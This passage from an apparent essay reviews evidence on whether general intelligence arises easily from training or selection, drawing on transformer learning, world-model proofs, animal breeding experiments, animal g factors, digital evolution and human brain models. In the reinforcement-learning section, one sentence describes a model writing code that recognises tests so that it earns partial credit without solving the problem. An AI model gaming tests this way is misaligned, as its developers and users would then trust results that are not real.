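Adding tasks helps because a larger random sample looks more like the smooth bell curve it came from, with fewer quirks for a network to memorise. A few well-chosen tasks can have the same effect. For tasks with three coefficients, Turnbull and Simon picked four that averaged to zero and spread equally in every direction. A simple network trained on only these four solved new tasks almost perfectly, and it hadn't begun to memorise after a billion examples. They then trained transformers on sets of 256 tasks. Transformers trained on ordinary random tasks learned the general method and later memorised, while those trained on tasks adjusted to remove one statistical quirk kept the general method throughout training.

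This supports part of Ngo's view, because it means the choice of tasks can matter far more than their number. But the researchers could choose four good tasks only because they knew exactly which distribution the new tasks would come from. A developer who wants a model to run a business or discover a drug doesn't know that distribution. Turnbull and Simon believe the same thing happens outside linear regression, but they haven't shown it. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) supports the older emphasis on the number of tasks, since in its model the loss on new tasks rises during training with 10 tasks but falls steadily with 100.

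The experiments also complicate the idea that a general method must be selected for. In the regression problem, memorising gets the best training score, but training reaches the general method first because it is simpler. Training does select the general method over the even simpler methods that come before it, because its loss is lower. Whether the network keeps the general method depends on whether it can go on to memorise.

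### What a general agent must contain

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that handles a wide enough range of long goals must contain a world model, meaning enough information to predict what each action will do in each situation. Such an agent can't rely only on a large stock of habits, such as "turn left at the red door", with no knowledge of what its actions lead to.

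Their proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent sees everything, can get from any state to any other, and always has at least two actions. The rules never change, though the outcome of an action can be random. A goal is a series of up to *n* steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such series. The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is 0 for a perfect agent and 1 for one with no guarantee.

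Let *P* be the true probability that an action in some state leads to some other state. Anyone who can watch what the agent does when given different goals can then work out an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If *P* is one half and a perfect agent can handle goals with 51 steps, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value. With 5,001 steps, it is within 0.01. An agent that succeeds half as often as a perfect one must handle goals about twice as long for the estimate to be equally precise.

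The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals and observing which one it pursues. Suppose we want to know how often a lever opens a gate. We can let the agent choose between two goals, the first achieved if the gate opens at most 30 times in 100 pulls and the second if it opens more often. Its first move shows which it has chosen. We then repeat the offer with 40, 50 and so on. If the lever works 70% of the time, a good agent will switch from the second goal to the first at around 70. An agent that switched at 20 would fail far too often to satisfy the assumption. We can therefore estimate the probability from the agent's choices, without looking inside it.

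Long goals are essential. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the next state can act perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. It only needs to know which action is best, and the same action can be best whether it works 10% of the time or 90%.

They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The more experience an agent had, the longer the goals it could handle and the more accurate the world model they recovered from it. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The original proof covers only environments that the agent sees in full. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment.

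The theorem is about what a general agent must contain. It suggests that environments with many long and varied goals strongly reward general intelligence, since an agent can't master such an environment without broad knowledge of how it works. But the theorem doesn't address whether training can produce such an agent, which is Ngo's other condition for an easy path. Training could still produce a network whose habits achieve the short goals and fail at the long ones.

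Richens and colleagues are more optimistic. Their proof requires the agent to be good at only a small set of simple goals, and a world model is in principle enough to plan for any other goal in the same environment. They suggest that abilities such as imagination and reasoning about cause and effect could have evolved from simple navigation problems in which failure meant death, without the complicated social life that some theories require. That would make the many helpful features Ngo lists in our ancestors' lives less important. But the argument starts from an animal that is already good at such problems, and the other theories are meant to explain how animals became good at them.

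The proof also doesn't distinguish a general method from memorising. A giant table with the right move for each of those goals would contain the same probabilities but would be useless for any other goal. To handle other goals, an agent needs a way to plan with what it knows, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it has one.

Finally, the agent is general only within one environment. Its goals vary but the rules stay the same, which Zhang and colleagues call task scaling. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with changed rules takes strictly more knowledge. An agent may know that two things always happen together, and plan well using that, without knowing which causes the other. If someone then interferes with one of them, the agent can't tell whether the other will change too.

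## When selection makes animals better learners

A transformer trained on a few tasks memorises them, while one trained on thousands can learn a general method. Similarly, natural selection can give an animal fixed responses to situations its ancestors met, or the ability to learn. Many birds start courting when the days get longer, without having to learn to. Birds can also learn to press a lever for food, although none of their ancestors ever saw a lever. Kawecki (2010) gives both examples in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, and points out that without learning, a response like lever-pressing would take many generations of selection to develop.

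### When learning pays

In 1991, the biologist David Stephens worked on the theory of when animals should evolve to learn. Learning should benefit animals when conditions vary but are fairly predictable within one animal's life, according to the summary in *What are the costs of learning?* (Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues, 2019).

Suppose that two kinds of berry grow on an island. One is nourishing and the other makes birds ill, but which is which sometimes changes. A bird with an inborn preference picks the good berry with probability *p*. A bird that learns picks it with probability *q*, but pays a cost *c* for the time, energy and bad berries that learning takes. If we measure the cost in the same units as the benefit, learning wins when

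$$q - c > p$$

With *q* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1, the learner's net score is 0.8. If the good berry changes so often between generations that an inborn preference is right only half the time, the learner does better, 0.8 to 0.5. If the good berry hardly ever changes and the inborn preference is right 95% of the time, the learner does worse, 0.8 to 0.95.

Learning is also a disadvantage if conditions change too fast. If the good berry switches at random every day, yesterday's experience is useless and *q* falls to 0.5. The learner's net score is then 0.4, so it would do better to guess.

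This suggests that only the right kind of breadth favours learning. Two kinds of berry are enough to favour it if they swap at the right rate, while inborn preferences could deal with a thousand kinds that never changed, as long as the birds' genes had room to encode them all.

For a long time, biologists had more theory than evidence about how learning evolves. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, wrote that biologists had "few hard facts" on the subject. Ten years later, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, found broad agreement that the predictability and speed of change matter. They also explained that this is hard to test by comparing living species, because researchers have to guess what conditions the species' ancestors faced. Breeding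 experiments avoid this problem because the researchers set the conditions.

### Oranges, pineapples and quinine

In 2002 Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki reported breeding fruit flies to learn better. In each generation, they gave the flies two surfaces to lay eggs on, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice. They added quinine, which flies can taste but not smell, to one of them. Three hours later the flies got a fresh pair with no quinine in either. Mery and Kawecki bred the next generation only from eggs laid on this second pair, on the fruit that hadn't been bitter before. They swapped the fruits every generation, so an inborn preference for orange would have been right only half the time. In terms of the berry example, they had set *p* to about 0.5.

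Neither the original flies nor the unselected control populations showed detectable learning on this test. Within two dozen generations, all the selected populations clearly learned. The control flies could reach similar scores with enough training, so selection had improved an ability the flies already had. The selected flies learned faster and still showed what they had learned after three hours, while the control flies had lost most of it after one.

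The researchers then tested whether the flies had become better only at learning about fruit. They put flies in a tube, blew in an odour and shook the tube violently, then blew in a second odour without shaking. When the flies then had to choose between the two, the selected flies avoided the odour paired with shaking more reliably than the controls did, and remembered it better a day later. In the fruit test, flies had learned by landing on food and tasting it, whereas here they were shaken whatever they did. Kawecki concludes that selection had improved a fairly general ability to learn what to avoid.

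This is clearly a by-product, since the flies were never selected for remembering which odour came before shaking. The transfer is fairly modest, though, because both tests required a fly to connect a smell with something unpleasant, and neither required planning or problem-solving.

Kawecki also mentions an experiment in which researchers selected flies directly for avoiding an odour that had been paired with shaking, and the flies didn't improve. The same skill did improve in the other experiment, where researchers selected for something else. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, but the result fits Ngo's view that the choice of task can matter a great deal.

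### Selecting for learning and getting climbing

A more recent attempt to breed better learners failed. In *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*, Hamlin, Baumann and colleagues (2025) started with a varied population of flies descended from 97 inbred lines. They taught hungry flies that one of two odours came with sugar, then put them at the bottom of a Y-shaped maze with one odour in each arm. Flies that climbed into the correct arm took the test again four hours later, and only those that were right both times could breed.

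After ten generations, the flies had not become better at learning. Among flies that made a choice in the first test, 52% of the selected flies and 51% of the controls chose correctly. In the memory test, the selected flies scored 54% and the controls 59%, a difference that could easily be chance. But 75% of the selected flies left the starting chamber in the first test, compared with 52% of the controls. Selection had made the flies better climbers, and their descendants still climbed more up to 36 generations after it stopped.

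A standard formula for selective breeding helps to explain this:

$$R = h^2 S$$

*S* is how far the chosen parents are above the average of their generation, and *R* is how far their offspring are above it. The heritability, *h*², is roughly the share of the differences between individuals that comes from their genes. Hamlin and colleagues estimated it at 0.07 for learning, 0.10 for memory and 0.61 for climbing in the first test. If the parents were ten points above average, their offspring would gain at most about 0.7 points in learning and six in climbing. The gains could be smaller because these estimates include effects of gene combinations that parents don't reliably pass on.

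Luck weakened selection further. A fly that climbed both times but chose at random had a one in four chance of passing both tests, so many of the parents had probably learned nothing. A fly that stayed at the bottom could not pass. So although the researchers wanted to select only for learning, the experiment rewarded climbing much more consistently.

Hamlin and colleagues acknowledge that ten generations may also have been too few. Still, this looks like one of Ngo's hard paths, because selection improved a narrow skill instead of the ability the researchers wanted.

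### What better learning costs

Flies can become better learners within two dozen generations, yet they hadn't already done so in the wild. One explanation is that learning has disadvantages. Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, found that as their flies became better learners, the flies' larvae became worse at competing with other larvae. The better learners also had shorter lives.

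The trade-off works in the other direction too. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) tested flies from populations bred for long life. When young, these flies learned almost 40% less well than ordinary flies, though the difference disappeared with age. Kawecki adds that flies bred to survive on poor food as larvae also became worse at learning.

In the berry example, raising *q* from 0.9 to 0.95 would lower the learner's net score from 0.8 to 0.75 if it also raised *c* from 0.1 to 0.2. Wild flies may already learn well enough that learning any better would lower their fitness.

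The drawbacks of better learning vary between species and don't always include having fewer offspring. *The quick are the dead*, a study of pheasants, found that birds that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild. It also describes male worms that researchers had bred to be better at learning about smells. These worms were less active and died sooner, but fathered more offspring.

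Researchers found almost no drawbacks to better learning in *Nasonia vitripennis*, a parasitic wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. Liefting and colleagues describe an experiment that began with eight groups of these wasps. The researchers let females feed on pupae for an hour on blue or yellow paper, and the next day released them in a maze with blue at one end and yellow at the other. They bred four of the groups only from females that went to the colour where they had fed, and chose the mothers at random in the other four.

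Over ten generations, the selected wasps' score rose from 23 to 34, on a scale where 0 means no learning and 100 means a perfect choice every time. Correct choices therefore rose from about 62% to 67%, though scores varied a lot from one generation to the next. In *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning*, Kraaijeveld, Oostra and colleagues (2018) report that the gain extended to other cues and rewards. They also found consistent genetic differences between selected and control wasps in 51 regions of the genome, though many of these had probably changed only because they lay close to genes that affected learning. If many genes each make a small difference to learning, selection can build on many small improvements.

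Liefting and colleagues checked whether better learning had drawbacks and found no clear difference in lifespan, body fat, leg length, eggs or offspring. An earlier study of the same wasps had found no difference in brain size either. The researchers then stopped selecting some wasps and selected others only once every six or seven generations. After 22 generations, the wasps no longer under selection scored about 17 points above the controls, and those still selected occasionally scored 25 points above.

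Liefting and colleagues concluded that the gain was slowly fading, which suggests that better learning is a slight disadvantage. That is plausible, but the occasional selection might instead have pushed the other wasps further ahead. Scores from different generations weren't comparable, so the researchers couldn't settle this by looking back at generation ten. Either way, most of the advantage seems to have lasted for a long time without selection for it.

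### Breeding guppies for bigger brains

Researchers in Sweden instead selected guppies for brain size, then tested whether the fish had become better learners. They began with three populations of 75 breeding pairs. After each pair had produced young, the researchers killed the parents and weighed their brains. They then bred from the offspring of the 20% of pairs with the largest brains for their body size and, separately, from the offspring of the 20% with the smallest.

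After only two generations of selection, fish bred for large brains had brains 9% bigger than those of fish bred for small brains. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) describes a test in which females had to learn whether food came with a card showing two symbols or one showing four. Large-brained females learned this better, but they also had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

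Large-brained male guppies did no better than small-brained ones when the reward was food. In the wild, however, a male's success depends mostly on finding females. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues therefore put a female at the end of a maze and tested 36 males once a day for two weeks (*A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning*, 2014). On the first day, both groups took about the same time to reach her. Over the last three days, the large-brained males averaged 47 seconds and the small-brained males 86. The two groups swam equally fast in other tests, so the large-brained males had probably learned the route better.

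"Large-brained" and "small-brained" only describe how the fish compare with each other. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*, compared both groups with unselected guppies after three generations. Compared with unselected males, the large-brained males had brains 3.9% heavier and the small-brained males had brains 8.1% lighter. About two thirds of the gap between the males therefore came from the reduction in the small-brained group. Part of the difference in maze performance may reflect what guppies lose with smaller brains rather than what they gain with larger ones.

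Two other biologists, Healy and Rowe, doubted that the number test measured intelligence. They suggested that the small-brained females might have eaten less during training and so had fewer chances to learn, or that the large-brained ones might have seen the symbols better. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the fish got no food outside the tests and all ate every day, and that large-brained fish didn't have especially large visual regions for their brain size. The reply about eating is convincing, but the one about vision is weaker, because when the whole brain is larger, its visual region is larger too.

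### Ten reversals

The large-brained guppies resemble a small real-world version of Ngo's thought experiment about giving animals more neurons. By the fifth generation, the two groups differed by about 15% in brain size and 12% in neuron count. In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning*, Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) tested whether the extra neurons helped fish learn a general rule.

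The researchers trained 96 female fish to find food under either a red or a yellow disc. After 30 trials they moved the food to the other colour, and they repeated this switch ten times. A fish could learn each switch separately, or it could learn the rule that when food is no longer under one colour, it is under the other. A fish that knew the rule would make only one mistake after each switch. Some animals do get better with each switch, which suggests that they have learned something like this rule.

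Both groups of guppies got worse over successive reversals. By the last day of the tenth, the small-brained fish were right 63% of the time and the large-brained fish 68%. But within each reversal, the large-brained fish learned the new colour faster. They also made more mistakes on the first trial after a switch, probably because they remembered the old colour better and went straight to it.

So the bigger brains made the fish better at a kind of learning they could already do, without giving them a new strategy. This is weak evidence about strategy, because no group of guppies learned the rule. Brain size might matter more in a species where some individuals can learn it. A 12% difference in neurons is also tiny compared with what Ngo imagined.

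The researchers later bred guppies for the size of the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, which is important for learning and decisions. In *Brain morphology correlates of learning and cognitive flexibility in a fish species*, Triki, Granell-Ruiz and colleagues (2022) tested females from the third generation. The two groups of females didn't yet differ in telencephalon size, so the researchers compared individuals. Fish with a larger telencephalon for their brain size learned a single reversal faster. Overall brain size made no clear difference.

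They also found that fish with a larger optic tectum, the main visual region, learned the first colour faster. This is weak evidence for Healy and Rowe's suspicion about vision. The researchers tested six brain measures on two tasks, and one weak result among twelve comparisons could easily be a fluke. The link between the telencephalon and reversal was much stronger.

After five generations, the two groups differed by about 10% in telencephalon size. In *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals*, Boussard, Ahlkvist and colleagues (2025) released 121 shoals of eight fish into a Y-shaped maze with a model predator in one arm. Shoals of fish with larger telencephalons took 50 seconds on average to get most of their members into the safe arm, compared with 75 seconds for the others. But they were no more accurate, and in both groups about six of the eight fish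 chose the safe arm first.

### Finding a g factor in animals

Breeding experiments show whether selection for one ability improves another. A second way to look for general ability is to give many animals the same set of tests and see whether those that do well on one also do well on the rest. If they do, a statistical method called factor analysis can summarise the pattern with a *g* factor. In the simplest version, animal *i*'s score on task *j*, measured relative to the average, is

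$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here *g* is a single number for each animal, and λ, the task's loading, is the correlation between *g* and scores on that task. The last term covers everything else, including task-specific skills and luck. If this model is correct, the correlation between any two tasks is the product of their loadings, and the square of a task's loading is the share of the variance in its scores that *g* accounts for.

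Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys. In one task, the monkeys saw food go behind the same barrier five times and then behind a different one, and had to resist returning to the first. This task had the highest loading, 0.54. Grabbing a swinging raisin had the lowest, 0.25. Reaching around a transparent barrier had a loading of 0.45, so its predicted correlation with the hidden-food task is 0.54 × 0.45, or about 0.24.

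All 11 loadings were positive, which supports a general factor, but a weak one. Squaring and averaging the loadings shows that *g* accounted for only about 13% of the differences between monkeys on a typical task, compared with about 40% in people. Some of this gap may come from noisy tests, since a briefly distracted monkey can fail a task it understands. The estimates are also rough because there were only 22 monkeys.

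Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) report in *A Modular Mind?* that a general factor accounted for 23 to 44% of the differences in studies of mice, similar to the human figure. But they caution that nearly all of the tests measured navigation, although researchers had described them as drawing on diverse abilities. Mice that are good at one maze may well be good at another without being generally intelligent.

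### Comparing species

Researchers have found stronger general factors when comparing species than when comparing individuals. Reader and colleagues compared 62 primate species on tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and extracting hidden food. One factor accounted for over 65% of the differences. Deaner and colleagues compared 24 groups of related species, and their study is often cited for a figure of 85%.

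Sources disagree about what the 85% means. Amici and colleagues describe it as the share of differences that a general factor explains. Banerjee and colleagues describe it as how often the general factor correctly predicts which of two groups does better on a task, and they compare it with their own success rate of 64.5% for pairs of tamarins. Banerjee and colleagues are probably right, because their description is more specific and they calculated the same measure themselves. A success rate of 85% is still high, but it isn't comparable with the 40% for people.

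When laboratories test different species in different ways, some of the apparent difference between species may also come from the testing. Amici and colleagues avoided this by using similar procedures on 99 animals from seven species, including chimpanzees, gorillas, spider monkeys and macaques. The animals did 17 tasks in four areas: self-control, memory, keeping track of moved objects, and understanding which cloth or string would pull in food. Some species did better overall, and differences between species that held across all four areas accounted for 17% of the variation. Differences specific to one area accounted for the same share.

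Even a strong general factor (*g*) across species wouldn't prove that the species share one general ability. Life in large groups might favour both coordination with others and reasoning by analogy, even if the two used separate parts of the brain. Species living in large groups would then do well on both, and a factor analysis would find a *g*.

### A factor that depends on the tests

Results within species are mixed too. According to Amici and colleagues, researchers have found positive correlations across tasks in honeybees but not in song sparrows. In chimpanzees, a single factor couldn't account for the results, and the spatial tasks required a separate factor.

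A study of pheasants shows why researchers may disagree. van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, raised chicks under identical conditions and gave 31 of them nine tasks. These included learning which of two colours hid a mealworm, reversing that choice, remembering a location and reaching around a transparent barrier. They found no significant general factor across all nine tasks. They then tried all 84 possible sets of six tasks, and 14 sets produced a significant factor that accounted for 28 to 35% of the differences in performance.

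A researcher who happened to choose one of those 14 sets could have reported general intelligence in pheasants, with figures close to those for mice, but any of the other 70 sets would have shown no sign of it. The chicks weren't very consistent even on similar tasks, such as two versions of colour learning. This makes a general factor harder to find, because a measurement that barely predicts the next measurement of the same skill can't predict a different skill well either. So the pheasant result is better evidence that these test scores are unreliable than that pheasants have no general ability.

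### Was general ability itself selected for?

Biologists disagree about whether selection acts on learning in general or on separate abilities for separate problems. A *g* factor can't settle this because it doesn't show why performance on different tasks is correlated. Banerjee and colleagues argue that a general factor is compatible with a mind made of specialised parts. Two programs that share no code can both run faster on a faster chip. Similarly, a difference in some basic property of nerve cells could make an animal better or worse at many unrelated tasks.

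Breeding experiments offer better evidence because the researchers know what they selected for. In flies and wasps, selecting for better learning on one task also improved learning with other cues, which suggests that selection changed parts of the brain that several kinds of learning share. Kawecki thinks people can learn to ride bicycles, play bridge and solve differential equations for a similar reason. None of these skills could have helped our ancestors survive, so the ability to learn them must be a by-product of selection for other kinds of learning.

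But selection can also make learning narrower. Rats easily learn to connect a taste with sickness, or a sight and sound with an electric shock, but find it harder to connect a taste with a shock. To test how such biases evolve, Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, bred flies for many generations in conditions where either colour or odour could signal a bad taste. According to *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what animals know from birth, the results support the idea that the reliability of past associations shapes what a species learns easily. If colour has reliably predicted a bad taste for many generations and odour has not, a fly does best to learn about colours and ignore odours, because considering every possible cue would only waste time and lead to mistakes.

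Both results fit the theory of when learning is advantageous. Selection favours learning where inborn responses fail, but it doesn't favour learning about things that have never affected survival or reproduction. Any wider ability has to come from parts of the brain that different kinds of learning share.

None of these experiments tested breadth directly, because each selected for performance on a single task or for the size of the brain or one of its regions. A direct test would be to breed one population of flies for performance on a single learning task and another for performance on a dozen, then compare the two populations on tasks that are new to both.

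## Whether general ability can be reached in small rewarded steps

When researchers bred fruit flies to learn better, the flies could already learn a little, and learning slightly better helped them immediately. An ability that helps only when complete may never appear, just as gradient descent may never learn parity.

This is hard to study in animals because most of the intermediate stages died out long ago. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) studied it in evolving computer programs.

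### Programs that evolved logic

Each program was a string of instructions that copied itself, making about one mistake for every 400 instructions copied. A population had room for 3,600 programs, and each new copy replaced an existing program. Programs with more energy ran faster and so made more copies. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing.

A program could get extra energy by performing any of nine logical functions on strings of 32 bits. The easiest, such as flipping every bit, doubled its energy. The hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. A program got no extra energy for EQU if even one bit was wrong. The shortest program the researchers could write to perform EQU had 19 instructions.

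When all nine functions earned energy, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When only EQU did, none of 50 evolved it, although these populations tried more programs on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). Zero out of 50 is consistent with a true success rate as high as about 6%, so EQU may still have been reachable, but the difference between the two conditions is far too large to be due to chance.

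No particular simpler function was essential. Lenski and colleagues tried 36 other conditions in which one or two of the simpler functions were not rewarded, with ten populations in each. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, and at least once in every condition. This is a point in favour of breadth, because if many different tasks can serve as steps, developers may not need to know which ones matter.

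The simpler functions helped because they shared parts with EQU. In one population, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. EQU depended on 35 of them, and 22 of those were also needed for simpler functions. Even a large number of tricks with nothing in common wouldn't supply parts in this way.

Evolving EQU sometimes required a harmful mutation first. In the same population, the mutation just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's rate of reproduction by more than half. Only two programs ever had this version, but the next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers undid the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. Three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU relied on a harmful mutation like this.

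Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, a commentary on the experiment, doubted that most real organisms could do the same, because their mutation rates are much lower. Suppose that a harmful mutation arises at rate μ₁ and reduces reproduction by a fraction *s*. It lasts about 1/*s* generations, and the mutation that makes it useful, which arises at rate μ₂, has to appear in that time. Such pairs therefore become established at a rate of roughly

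$$\frac{\mu_1 \mu_2}{s}$$

If both mutation rates were a thousand times lower, helpful single mutations would be a thousand times rarer, but these pairs would be a million times rarer. Real animals should therefore depend more heavily on paths where every step helps. However, Barton and Zuidema note that a genome can change in a huge number of ways, which makes it more likely that at least one increases fitness. A network with billions of weights may have the same advantage.

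Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that could be built from simpler useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That is a good answer to the question of whether complex abilities can evolve at all, but whether general intelligence has useful simpler stages is still in dispute. EQU is a narrow skill built from simpler ones, and nobody has identified a similar set of skills that leads to reasoning.

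### Sixteen attempts without a reward

Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. Suppose that a model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of any success in 16 | Average number of such problems per group with a success |
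|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56% | 2 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 7 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 625 |

A common training method compares each attempt with the average of its group. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, the average reward is 1/16. The successful attempt is then 15/16 above average and each failure is 1/16 below, so training makes the steps in the successful attempt more likely. If all 16 fail, they all get the same score, so training doesn't make any of them more likely, even if one was nearly right.

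The model also learns nothing from a problem if every attempt succeeds. At a success rate of 99%, every attempt succeeds on 85% of problems. The useful problems are those the model solves only some of the time, and these change as it improves.

A curriculum, which orders tasks from easy to hard, can keep the problems in this range. If the model gets each step of a four-step proof right one time in ten, it will complete the whole proof once in 10,000 attempts. But if the developers supply the first three steps, it will finish the proof one time in ten, and 81% of groups will contain a success. Once the model can reliably do the last step, the developers can supply only two steps, then one, then none.

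Lenski and colleagues rewarded all nine functions from the start, without putting them in order, and the populations generally evolved the easier ones first. A broad enough mixture of tasks might work as a curriculum in the same way, as long as some are easy enough to start on.

Developers can also give partial credit, such as a quarter of a point for each correct step. Attempts then get different scores even when none succeeds. But a model may learn to collect the partial credit and never go further. For example, if it earns points for each test its code passes, it may write code that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem.

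The size of the final reward matters. In 20 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation that produced it also destroyed at least one simpler function. Most of these mutations would have been harmful if EQU had not been rewarded. EQU's reward could outweigh the loss because it multiplied a program's energy by 32, while the simpler functions multiplied it by 2 to 16. A learner with hundreds of narrow tricks may have no comparably large reward to offset such losses.

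Pretraining makes the first successes much more common. A model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular 20-token answer about once in 10^94 attempts, whereas a pretrained model already writes plausible attempts. If pretraining raises the success rate from 0.0001 to 0.05, about 350 times as many groups of 16 attempts contain a success to learn from.

The success of RL on language models is therefore only partial evidence that reasoning can be reached in small rewarded steps. RL can strengthen a way of thinking that a model already uses occasionally, but for language models the first examples mostly come from text written by people who could already reason.

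### Why human brains grew

Human ancestors had no such text. Their brains tripled in size over about four million years, although brain tissue takes a lot of energy to grow and run. There are three main accounts of why larger brains were worth that energy.

On the ecological account, bigger brains helped our ancestors find, store and prepare food. On the social account, they helped people cooperate, form alliances and outwit each other. This could have worked like a curriculum that nobody designed, since cleverer rivals would have kept making the problem harder. On the cultural account, the benefit came from teaching and learning what others had worked out.

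Researchers usually test these accounts by comparing species, but such comparisons are hard to interpret. If species with larger groups have larger brains, group life may have favoured big brains, or big brains may have made large groups possible.

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, built a mathematical model instead. Its simulated females divide their energy between the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The brain uses energy to learn and remember skills, and those skills bring in more energy. Females can face four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another female, or with a partner against another pair. The researchers fixed the energy each tissue needs, mostly at measured values, and searched for the mixture of challenges that would produce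 the brain and body sizes of a modern woman.

The best mixture was about 60% facing nature alone, 30% cooperating against nature and 10% competing between groups, with almost no competition between individuals. In the model's account of our ancestors, only facing nature alone made brains bigger, so these percentages aren't shares of the credit for brain growth. Cooperation made brains smaller, because a female could rely on her partner's skills and put less energy into her own. Competition could start an arms race, but large-brained rivals made energy so hard to get that growing a large brain often stopped being worthwhile.

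Even those produced a human-sized brain only if a female who already had many skills still gained a good deal from learning another. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture made this possible, because skilled people could keep learning from others. In his commentary *Sizing up human brain evolution*, McElreath (2018) pointed out that the model doesn't include culture, so the connection is speculative. He added that some of the results depend on details such as exactly how skill affects reproduction.

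The model's close match to human brain and body size is limited evidence because the researchers could adjust three numbers in the mixture of four challenges, and they chose them to match only two, the adult weights of the brain and body. The model also gave roughly the right lengths for childhood and adolescence, which is better evidence. But the researchers had set several other values by hand to fit human growth, so this was not a fully independent test.

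### Selection for something else

The 2018 model gave only the end point of evolution. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) added the path evolution takes to get there. In the model, brains grew to human size without any direct selection for brain size or skill.

All the simulated females have the same chance of surviving from one age to the next, and their fertility depends directly only on how many mature ovarian follicles they have. (Follicles are the structures that release eggs.) Direct selection therefore acts only on follicles. Brain size *b* changes over evolutionary time τ according to

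$$\frac{db}{d\tau} = \iota \sum_j L_j S_j$$

Here ι depends on how often mutations arise, *S*ⱼ is the strength of direct selection for more follicles at age *j*, and *L*ⱼ measures how closely inherited changes in brain size are associated with changes in follicles at that age. If every *L* were zero, brains would stay the same size. In the model, genes that made brains bigger also tended to give females more follicles later in life, so selection for follicles enlarged the brain.

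In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) call the human brain in this model a by-product. If they are right, this seems to count against the claim that intelligence had to be selected for.

But brains and follicles go together in the model largely because a larger brain holds more skills, skills bring in more energy, and a female with more energy can grow more follicles. González-Forero also calculated *total* selection, which includes indirect effects like these, and found that it was positive for skill at every age. Skill raised the number of offspring, so it was selected for in the ordinary sense. By the stricter standard, a hawk's eyesight would also be a by-product if it only helped the hawk catch food and so lay more eggs.

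The 2024 model is therefore a better example of indirect selection than of intelligence appearing for no reason of its own. Total selection on brain size was positive early on but slightly negative by the end, so the final brains were a little larger than ideal.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that the lack of direct selection follows from the model's assumptions. According to KLI, an Austrian research institute, confirming that the brain was a by-product would at least require comparing this model with others that include selection for cognition. In *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, the introduction to a collection of papers, Leadbeater and Thornton (2025) call the idea intriguing but say there is no explanation yet for why fertility became so tightly linked to brain size. The model also doesn't match some of the fossils. Its Neanderthals reach their full brain size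 far too early, and the brains of its *Homo habilis*, an early human species, fluctuate between 400 grams and almost a kilogram before stabilizing.

The outcome depended on the starting point, which is the most relevant result for hard paths. Under the conditions that produced modern humans, a population with large-bodied ancestors evolved human-sized brains, but in a population with small-bodied ancestors the brain shrank to nothing. Both populations faced the same challenges, so a good environment wasn't enough. However, when females' only challenge was dealing with nature on their own, brains also grew in populations with small-bodied ancestors.

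Brain size is also not the same as general intelligence. *Heliconius* butterflies have unusually large mushroom bodies, the parts of an insect's brain important for memory. Leadbeater and Thornton describe research in which these butterflies had better long-term visual memory than related species but were no better at learning about smells. Our ancestors' brains may also have grown partly for narrow reasons. *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand* links larger brains to controlling fine hand movements, and suggests that skilled hands may have had far-reaching effects on thinking. If so, dexterity could have been one of the smaller steps, useful in its own right and later for something else.

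### The first speaker

Language is a hard case for any step-by-step account because of the circle that Byrnes pointed out: speaking and understanding each need the other.

Suppose that a mutation lets its carriers exchange simple messages with each other. A carrier gains a benefit *b* if everyone it meets is also a carrier, and pays a cost *c* for the extra brain tissue. If a share *x* of the population has the mutation, it is worth having only when

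$$xb > c$$

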